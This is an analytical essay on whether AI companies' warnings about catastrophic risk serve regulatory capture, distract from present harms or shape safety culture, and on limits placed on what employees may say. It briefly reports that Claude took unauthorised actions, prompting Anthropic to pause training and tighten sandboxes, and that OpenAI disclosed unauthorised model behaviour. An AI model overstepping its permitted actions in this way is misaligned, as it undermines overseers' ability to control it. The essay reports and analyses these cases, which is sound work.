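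The companies' replies did not address his point. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which its record supports. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". OpenAI representatives had also argued that independent auditors were necessary if the government would not regulate. That is a fair argument, given that the president has called talk of danger to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. Still, the federal agency already tests some models, and the companies could have asked Congress to strengthen it.

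Two days after the story appeared, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", Infobae reported, but it can't be enforced in court. Nothing else in the companies' political record comes as close to regulatory capture, because the industry promised to supervise itself and Congress passed no law.

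It is less clear that the warnings got the companies into the room. Meta and Nvidia signed the same agreement, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Trump during a phone call on stage at a conference that there was too much alarmism about AI. Anthropic, which had warned the most, had fared worst with this administration. It had lost its dispute with the Pentagon and then lost the use of its best model for 18 days. Democrats were more receptive, and some Democratic governors hurried to show that they took the warnings seriously. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes suspected that the companies were preparing for a change of power in the midterms.

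Rolfes also described how the largest laboratories could shut out competitors without any law. If investors and chipmakers come to believe that only those laboratories are safe, they will give them the money and chips, and smaller companies will be unable to grow. This advantage would come from a reputation for safety, so it belongs with the evidence on investors and customers more than with regulatory capture.

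### The distraction argument

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, gave the Associated Press a different explanation of what the companies gain. She thinks talk of future catastrophe is more comfortable for them than talk of data centres, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war. Her strongest example is military AI, which people are already using to kill other people. She does not deny that extreme risks exist, but she objects that other safety risks become a lower priority.

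The linguist Emily Bender goes further, regarding the warnings as one more unsupported claim of power that draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Technology leaders reply that they are warning about a future that is coming anyway, and that safety is a priority both now and later, according to Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. Bender's criticism depends on the warnings being inaccurate, because attention to a real danger of extinction would not be a distraction, but Shoker's would apply even if the danger were real.

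The philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues set out the argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate the public discussion of policy while asking for self-regulation;
- companies turn the public discussion towards future risks;
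- political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that does not exist yet.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Together, the premises imply that such talk does distract from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt every step of this argument. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they have money and connections, and they usually use their position to play down risks. Companies also respond quickly when a present harm threatens their reputation. In 2024 Google withdrew an image generator that had produced historically false pictures, and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes, which are faked images or recordings of real people, in the same year he vetoed SB 1047.

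Their broadest objection is that attention isn't a fixed quantity. Someone who starts to worry about extinction may become more suspicious of AI in general, and requiring companies to test their models can catch present harms as well as future ones. They concede some trade-offs remain. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing about a machine that escapes human control.

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks and would lose support if people came to see its subject as a distraction. That is a reason to check the paper's argument, but most of it holds up. Its weakest parts are those that later events count against. California has since passed a law aimed mainly at catastrophic risks, and the White House agreement of September 2026 looks very much like executives dominating a discussion and securing self-regulation.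 However, neither event shows that lawmakers neglected anything else.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

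The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the groups. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

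| Rating | Scale | Study | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
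| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but generally did not change how much they worried about present harms. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are increases, though only one of these is clearly more than chance. The seventh, from the May study, is a fall of 0.42 points that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This fall is the paper's best evidence that the headlines distract people from present harms, but the larger June study did not reproduce it.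 People in the June study also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

These experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least for the few minutes of a survey. But an institution could be distracted even if the people in it cared about the same things as before. Participants could rate every danger a 9, while a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings. A foundation director might rate biased hiring software at 8 out of 10 both before and after reading about extinction, and still move half of her grants to preventing extinction.

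People can also worry about a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Most of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a professional interest in what works. If they are right, a company could benefit from moving the conversation from jobs to extinction, because people would be less likely to act even if they were no less worried about jobs. Amodei's warnings about jobs do not fit that strategy.

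### Where institutions put their attention

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and effects of AI after its release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies had produced about 8 papers on misinformation and the universities 53. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots.

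Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "ideology" of existential risk, in which the model itself is the source of danger and research therefore focuses on what happens before release. They argue for this explanation but do not test it. The commercial incentive alone could be a sufficient explanation, because a company that studied how its chatbot harms users would be producing evidence for the people suing it. The universities had no such products to protect but neglected the same topics almost as much, partly because companies withhold the data on how people use their models. The percentages also refer to all research on generative AI, most of which is about making models work better, so research on extinction can't have taken the place of the missing 94 per cent.

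Much of the companies' safety research concerns *alignment*, or getting a model to do what people intend. Some of this research grew out of fears of catastrophe, but it also makes chatbots follow instructions, which is why customers will pay for them. Counting all of it as work on extinction risk would exaggerate how much attention that risk diverts from other problems.

The evidence on journalism is more limited. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarming coverage of AI often used themes of existential risk, but this research does not show which stories editors dropped to make room. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that internet searches about AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction spread, and that organisations working on ethics kept receiving funding. Those figures are more useful here, although funding that held steady might have grown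 without the warnings.

By late 2023, discussion of AI's dangers had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in its reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. But a British House of Lords committee considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

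The American elections of 2026 are a harder test for the distraction argument, because they followed months of the companies' loudest warnings yet. If those warnings could draw attention away from present harms, they should have done so then. Instead, candidates campaigned on data centres, electricity bills and jobs, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, NDTV Profit reported. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of the main recipients of Public First's money, promised afterwards to regulate chatbots. Ossoff talked about bunkers and extinction in a speech that was also about wealth and power. This looks more like the pattern that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* describes, in which one fear about AI strengthens the others.

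Officials can be distracted even when voters are not, and Congress had still passed no general law on AI by the time people voted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and strongly fears extinction, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was dissipating the political will that had built up. He thinks they are drawing attention away from government action against the danger they describe. An unenforceable promise to hire auditors would disappoint both Kokotajlo, who wants action on future harms, and Shoker, who wants action on present ones.

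## What public warnings do to safety culture

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so much depends on what employees do when they notice something wrong. If an engineer gets a worrying test result a week before a launch, whether she reports it and whether anyone delays the launch depend on the company's *safety culture*, the shared habits that affect whether people notice, report and act on danger, even when that requires a sacrifice.

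### From Chernobyl to hospital wards

The term "safety culture" comes from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 26 April that year, operators at the Soviet nuclear plant were running a test with several safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, control rods with graphite tips entered the reactor and briefly sped up the reaction they should have stopped. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Soviet Lithuania had observed this effect in 1983, but nobody had corrected the design, and Chernobyl's operators did not understand the danger.

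In 1991 the group explained what a safety culture requires. An organisation's leaders must state a safety policy and provide the staff and money to carry it out. Managers must make clear who is responsible for what, check the work, and reward people for being careful. Everyone else must ask questions, follow procedures and pass on what they know. Of these, a public warning resembles only the statement of policy.

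Organisations can't fix mistakes that nobody reports. In 1996 the management researcher Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. The best-led teams had the highest recorded error rates, though she had expected them to make the fewest mistakes. She attributed this to nurses on those teams being less afraid to speak up. If two wards each make 20 mistakes a month, and one reports 15 while the other reports 5, the more honest ward looks three times as dangerous. American aviation had already acted on a similar idea. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator usually does not penalise those who report promptly.

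The same problem arises with AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and said it would regularly publish more, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Counting such reports against a company would rank OpenAI below one that published none.

Researchers usually measure safety culture with questionnaires, which work only if people believe their answers are anonymous. In 1980 Dov Zohar published a survey of workers in 20 Israeli factories that included questions about how seriously managers took safety. The workers' answers agreed fairly well with safety inspectors' rankings of the factories. Researchers also interview staff, watch them work and count reported near misses.

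Warnings might change these habits by committing managers to something, taking the place of action, attracting careful people, or giving everyone a reason to hurry.

### Promises that staff can cite

A public promise may help the engineer with the worrying test result. If her company has said publicly that it will not release a model that fails the test, she can ask her manager to keep the promise, and the manager knows that a reporter may ask about it too. This works best when the promise contains a number or a clear condition, because a general statement like "We take safety seriously" gives her almost nothing to cite.

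In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that such AI could lead to human extinction and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured to date.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because "to date" limited the total to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company planned to spread the team's share over four years. If the total were 100 units, for example, the team could expect 20, or about 5 a year. Once OpenAI was using 500 units a year, the team's 5 would be 1 per cent of its computing.

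In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike resigned the same month. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had led the team and knew what it received.

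The team did not get the computing power it was promised, but the promise made that failure easier to see because it included a number. Without one, Leike's complaint would have been one manager's opinion about how much was enough.

Anthropic has since published figures showing that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, Soni reports. In the research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

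Anthropic's 6 per cent and the 20 per cent OpenAI promised are not directly comparable, because the percentages refer to different totals and Anthropic's covers one week. Computing is also an imperfect measure of effort, since some safety research needs many people and few chips. Anthropic's figure will be more useful if the company keeps publishing it, as it says it will, because employees and outsiders could then object if it fell. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic adds that it would expect its numbers to shift if AI developers coordinated a slowdown, but it does not promise to change them on its own.

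### The retreat from pause pledges

The strongest promises were in the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

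A conditional pledge has a serious argument behind it, since a company that stops alone may only lose its lead to a less careful one. But the condition takes away most of what the engineer could use. Under the old kind of pledge, she had to show that a model had crossed a threshold. Now she may also have to show that competitors in several countries have agreed to stop, which she can neither know nor influence. The institute also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals for a coordinated slowdown did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

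The institute's other findings suggest that staff at some companies lack a clear way to stop a release. It asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

The index covers nine companies. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged the grades in each area and then averaged the area scores. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. "Existential safety" means readiness to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

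| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
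| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic, whose leaders warn most, came first in the index, and Mistral, whose leaders dismiss the danger, came last. This is some evidence against the idea that warnings merely replace precautions. But the evidence is weakened because one indicator is whether a company's leaders acknowledge extreme risks, so the warnings themselves earn credit. Anthropic also did well in areas where warnings don't count, such as safety frameworks. Mistral, however, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards.

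Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its fears. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. The institute relied mainly on public documents and could not verify what companies told it. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

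### Talk in place of action

Organisation theorists use the term *decoupling* for a gap between what an organisation announces and what it does. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt policies because society expects them, then keep those policies apart from their daily work and avoid close inspection that would reveal the gap. In 2001 James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported that many large American companies had announced plans to buy back their own shares, which usually pleases investors, and then bought few or none.

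OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to the superalignment team looks like decoupling. The Future of Life Institute found something similar at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and summarised it as safety rhetoric outpacing behaviour. The institute was comparing the companies' conduct with their leaders' reassuring statements, so the finding supports the view that companies exaggerate how careful they are. Critics of danger messages could easily misuse it as evidence that companies exaggerate the danger.

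Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 is harder to call empty talk, because the company interrupted product work when it could have appeared careful just by announcing a review. After Claude took unauthorised actions, Anthropic paused training in some environments to improve monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the closed systems where it tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could finish.

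But incidents prompted those measures, and Anthropic disclosed some of them only afterwards, so the measures don't show that public warnings had made the company more careful. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

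### Safety work that is really capability work

A company can also appear to keep its promise to do safety research by relabelling other work. This is one form of *safetywashing*, which means presenting ordinary or commercial work as a contribution to safety. Alignment research is well suited to this because it also makes chatbots easier to sell.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested how closely language models' scores on safety tests follow their general ability. They combined each model's scores on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one ability score and compared it with the model's safety scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that a safety test ranked the models exactly as ability did, and 0 would mean no relation. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A company could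 therefore train a bigger model for commercial reasons and report the higher score as progress on safety. But some dangers grew with ability. For example, more capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

The study covered the models and tests of its time and did not examine anyone's motives. A high correlation does not make a test worthless, because a model that knows more misleads its users less often. In 2025 Ren and another group published a better test of honesty, MASK. The researchers ask a model a neutral question to find out what it treats as true, then pressure it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but no more honest.

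Anthropic's rule of counting dual-purpose work as capability work guards against this kind of relabelling if the company applies it strictly, but Anthropic still decides which work advances both goals equally.

### Who joins and who leaves

Warnings may change a company by changing who works there. A researcher who fears AI would probably choose an employer that admits the danger over one that dismisses it. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that many candidates had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and wrote that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

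If Amodei is right, a reputation for caution can improve other companies too. But he is describing his own company's success. Mowshowitz also points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite its safety practices even if they don't care about them.

Recruitment can also move careful people between laboratories without adding any. If there are ten laboratories with ten worried researchers each, and one becomes known for its warnings and attracts five from each of the others, it will have 55 and they will have 5 each. Its safety culture may improve, but the other nine will have fewer people who object to a risky launch. Something like this has happened at OpenAI, which lost the founders of Anthropic and later Leike.

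There is good evidence that many employees are worried. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 people at frontier AI companies warned that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. A month or two later, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had evidently decided that worried people should not stay.

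Worried employees don't necessarily question their managers. Amodei leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which quotes the *Washington Post*. This fits the nuclear experts' recommendation that leaders talk regularly about danger. But people who joined because they admired a leader's judgement may find it harder to tell him he is wrong.

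In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz finds Anthropic's technical staff more thoughtful about danger than people at other laboratories, but he has also met employees who assume that Anthropic will muddle through because it is better run than its competitors. These are one well-connected observer's impressions, drawn mainly from people willing to talk to him. Anthropic's growth may also be changing the mix of employees. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing some of the allies in the safety movement who helped to build it.

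### Danger as a reason to hurry

AI companies usually defend building what they fear by saying that someone less careful would build it anyway. This argument can also make their staff hurry. Olson quotes Anthropic's June 2026 version in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* The company wrote that slowing down AI that improves itself would be good, but that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe".

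The engineer with the worrying test result wants to spend two more weeks investigating it. Her manager agrees that the technology could be catastrophic, and replies that this is why the company can't let a careless competitor get ahead. A more frightening warning makes his reply stronger. He could also give the same reply every time, so a long series of reasonable decisions might leave no time for safety at all.

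The argument has a limit, though, because a company with a lead can delay for a while and stay ahead. In a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American companies lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months at most and are rarely more than a few months apart from each other. Fear of China is therefore not a good enough reason to reject a two-week delay. Fear of another American company is a better excuse, but an agreement between a few companies under one government could remove it.

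The employees who signed the July letter drew that conclusion. They accepted that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow everyone down together. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but doing so required little sacrifice because it asked for preparations and did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

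### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei made a more demanding public commitment on 12 September 2026 with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was helping to develop itself and advancing too quickly for the companies to be fully in control. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises the proposal in three stages. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, then laboratories in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China. Anthropic committed to the first stage. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

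Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer's blog post, treats this as part of a pattern of warnings close to product launches and fundraising. But with several launches a year and almost constant fundraising, nearly any essay would have fallen close to one or the other. The essay did not stop the next launch, but the release doesn't strictly contradict it, because Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down and Anthropic must have trained the model before he published.

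In October, a draft federal law that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches, it would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Critics said this would undo parts of SB 53, the California law Anthropic had publicly endorsed. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that part, and in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had doubted that the draft was better than no federal law. Anthropic's public position seems to have worked as a commitment, since critics could hold the company to it, but they learned that the draft differed from that position only because it leaked.

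In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make it work). WPXI reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work.

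Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October, when it wrote among the investor risks in its S-1 that it had recently put off pretraining by more than a month to protect the weights from theft. So the November essay did not cause the delay, although the September one might have. Nobody outside the company can check the original start date, but even the sceptical Tech Trenches believes Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk.

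The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that strongly fears AI takeover, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic stopped one training run and let the rest of its research continue. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

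Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't confirm its assumptions. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing would provide "even an extra year or two".

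These forecasts depend on guesses about how much AI will speed up research, and the project stresses that they are uncertain. They also leave out some possible benefits of a delay. Better protection of the weights could prevent a theft even if the delay did not postpone dangerous capabilities. A company that has practised stopping once may also find it easier to stop again, which Lifland sees as a benefit of the 14-day wait. Who can enforce the wait matters for safety culture. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety rather than capability research, and has named nobody to check that it keeps to the 14 days.

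### Who has looked inside

The best-known outside reviews of AI companies did not measure safety culture. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and interviewed staff, but they were studying how fast its AI was improving. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR gets access only at the company's discretion, an arrangement far less independent than bank examination. Anthropic now plans to give six METR employees access much like its own staff's, which would at least let them see how people behave near a launch.

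The Future of Life Institute came closer to the subject by grading whether employees can safely report concerns. But it sent its 35-question survey to the companies, and five of the nine answered. It concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a self-assessment under five headings, none of which is safety culture.

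Most of the remaining evidence comes from former employees. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He argued that the problem went deeper than particular rules or laws, and wrote, "We need to talk about culture." His job let him see closely how OpenAI's private findings became public statements, but people who resign in protest are probably not typical of those who stay.

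Zohar's method would suit these companies. Outsiders could survey every employee anonymously, asking whether a manager had ever discouraged them from reporting a problem, or whether they expected a failed test to delay a launch. If they repeated the survey before and after a major public warning, and did the same at companies that had issued none, they could begin to separate the warning's effect from other changes. The companies would have to publish even embarrassing results, and employees would have to trust that they could not lose their jobs or shares for answering honestly.

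## What employees are allowed to say

An employee who answered such a survey honestly would take a risk that her chief executive does not take when he warns about extinction on a podcast, because he helps decide what the company makes public. An engineer who tells a reporter that the company skipped a safety test before a launch may be breaking her contract, even if it is true.

In September 2026 both kinds of warning came from OpenAI. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down. At the end of the month the *New York Times* reported staff complaints that the company supervised its model tests poorly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the newspaper found that executives had dismissed these complaints to avoid delaying releases. The public heard Altman's warning the day he gave it but learned of the employees' warnings only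 through a newspaper.

This difference limits what outsiders can learn from danger messages. A company may publish a test result that makes its model look frighteningly capable and withhold one that makes its managers look careless. Its published warnings could then all be true and still give a misleading overall picture.

### How companies control what staff say

New employees at AI companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement that covers information the company has not published and usually still applies after they leave. The company can publish the same information whenever it likes, so an executive may be free to announce a test result that an engineer could not disclose without breaching the agreement.

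A non-disparagement agreement forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company, so it covers opinions as well as secrets. A former engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call her old employer reckless, as long as she doesn't reveal unpublished facts to support this. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't call it reckless. Companies usually ask for a non-disparagement agreement when somebody leaves, often in exchange for severance pay, and someone who would rather speak freely can turn the money down.

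Refusing is much harder when the company threatens shares the employee has already earned. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Someone promised $2 million in shares over four years has typically earned half of them after two years. Losing the unvested half by leaving is normal, but a company that threatens the vested half is threatening to take back pay for work already done.

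Companies also have gentler ways to control what employees say. Researchers usually need approval before they publish, so a manager can stop a paper without threatening anyone. Worried staff can report concerns through internal channels, but this also keeps the complaint inside the company. If an engineer raises a concern a week before a launch and has to wait a month for an answer, reporting it internally has mainly kept her from speaking publicly before the launch.

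### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, a few days after Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI, Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreement the company gave to departing employees. Willison (2024) reproduces the central passage. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

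Daniel Kokotajlo had refused. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He has said that this was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. In a post that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints, he admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". He said he had not known about the provision and should have.

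The threat could keep employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and if it silenced everyone, OpenAI would never have to. An employee who saw a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 million by speaking out would face an expected loss of $200,000, and nobody would pay her for the criticism.

Vox's next article made Altman's ignorance harder to believe. It described company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. In two cases, the company gave people only seven days to sign their exit papers. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them closely, but that would mean nobody at the top was checking how the company treated its critics.

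On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from the agreements. The main exception was agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee got the message, and that anyone still bound by the contract could not say so.

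OpenAI's leaders had warned the public about AI for years while the company's contracts stopped former staff from criticising it. Because the terms covered every kind of criticism, they would have hidden safety problems whether or not OpenAI intended that. They don't prove that it did, since a company might want such terms simply to avoid embarrassment.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI all signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name.

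The signatories pointed out that the companies themselves had acknowledged serious risks, including human extinction. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
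- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Companies have the most reason to resist the fourth principle, because an employee could decide that a process had failed and then publish whatever she liked. To limit this, the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. That process would include regulators and an outside organisation, so the company could not block a complaint by ignoring it, and an employee would find it hard to claim that nobody had listened.

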